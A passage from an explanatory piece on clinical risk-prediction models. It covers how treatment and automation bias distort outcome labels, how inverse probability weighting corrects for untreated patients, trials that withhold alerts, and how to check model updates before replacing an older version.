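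Clinicians' confirmations can also make a model worse. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated repeated model updates on intensive care data in *Hidden risks of machine learning applied to healthcare*, which *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) cites. When clinicians always adopted the model's answer as the label, its false positive rate rose with each update. Retraining on labels affected by automation bias would therefore lead to more false alarms, while careless dismissals would make the model miss more patients.

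### Estimating what would have happened without treatment

Developers can begin by recording which alerts clinicians saw and what treatment followed. Vaid recommends that health systems track the people affected by a model's predictions (Medical Xpress, 2023). Drug records provide some of this information automatically, but staff would need extra time to document closer observation or a decision to wait. The log would also show who ignored which alert. If managers use it to judge staff, clinicians may give answers that protect themselves instead of the ones they believe.

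Recording treatment does not by itself remove the bias. Suppose staff treat only 60 of the 100 patients who triggered an alert, mostly those who look seriously ill.

| | All patients | Left untreated | Untreated patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look seriously ill | 50 | 10 | 7 |
| Look mildly ill | 50 | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 10 |

Leaving out the treated patients gives a risk of 10 in 40, or 25%, which is still too low because most of the untreated patients looked only mildly ill.

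Causal methods try to correct for this difference. One of them, inverse probability weighting, gives each untreated patient extra weight to represent similar patients who received treatment. The ten seriously ill untreated patients represent all 50 seriously ill patients, so each counts five times. The 30 mildly ill untreated patients represent all 50 mildly ill patients, so each counts about 1.67 times. Seven of the seriously ill untreated patients and three of the mildly ill ones deteriorated, so the estimate is 7 × 5 + 3 × 1.67, or about 40 deteriorations in 100 patients, which is the correct answer.

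Like the adjusted TREWS estimates, this estimate is reliable only if the records show how ill each patient looked. The method also fails when staff treat everyone, because no untreated patients are left to represent the treated ones. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment, ideally trained on data from randomised trials. They warn that such models need detailed data and may require too much computing to run in real time. A wrong assumption could also harm patients, for example by making an effective treatment look useless.

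Withholding some alerts at random would provide more direct evidence. If 40% of flagged patients deteriorate without an alert, a hospital would need to withhold about 90 alerts to estimate that figure to within ten percentage points. About 36 of those patients would deteriorate. If staff did not notice the danger on their own, 18 of the 36 would miss treatment that could have saved them. Withholding alerts is easier to justify while doctors are still unsure whether the alerts help.

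Cluster-randomised trials assign whole units or hospitals to work with or without the model, which avoids hiding an alert from a team that expects to see it. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) also recommends comparing outcomes and the number of alerts between randomised groups. But Balcarcel and colleagues note that trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

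Independent adjudication doesn't require withholding alerts, but it relies on doctors' opinions of what would have happened without treatment. It also takes time. If two doctors each spent ten minutes on each of 100 alerts, the work would take about 33 hours in total, some of which they might otherwise spend with patients.

A hospital could combine these methods by using a causal method for most alerts, asking independent doctors to review a random sample, and withholding alerts only in a formal trial with ethical approval.

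### Replacing one version with another

Even with good labels, retraining may be the wrong response to a decline in performance. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems after launch. The systems' predicted risks often became unreliable before their ranking of patients did. Missing and delayed data gave earlier warnings than patients' outcomes, which took time to reach the record. The study excluded systems that developers had retrained, so it can help a hospital decide when to investigate but doesn't show whether retraining would work.

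*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause of a decline in the model's performance before retraining, and having a plan to restore the old version. For example, if blood results have started arriving an hour late, repairing the connection to the laboratory makes more sense than retraining the model to work without them. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* proposes a separate monitoring program that stays fixed while the model changes. Developers would test this program on data not used for the update and report how often it led them to restore an earlier version.

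An update can also take alerts away from patients whom the old version caught. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examined a model that gained laboratory results for only some hospital visits. The researchers looked at the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk. Among patients who needed admission but had no laboratory results, the share the model caught fell by 72% to 80% in every racial group, compared with ordinary retraining. For patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, the share fell from 6.3% to 0.7%.

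Retraining on clinicians' corrections could have a similar effect if most corrections concern one type of patient. Freezing the original model and adding a separate term for laboratory results kept patients without results in the same order, but patients with results still moved ahead of them. Changes to the model reduced the problem but did not solve it, while changing how the software selected patients for the alert list largely prevented it. Before installing an update, a hospital should compare which patients each version would flag, as well as the versions' overall accuracy.
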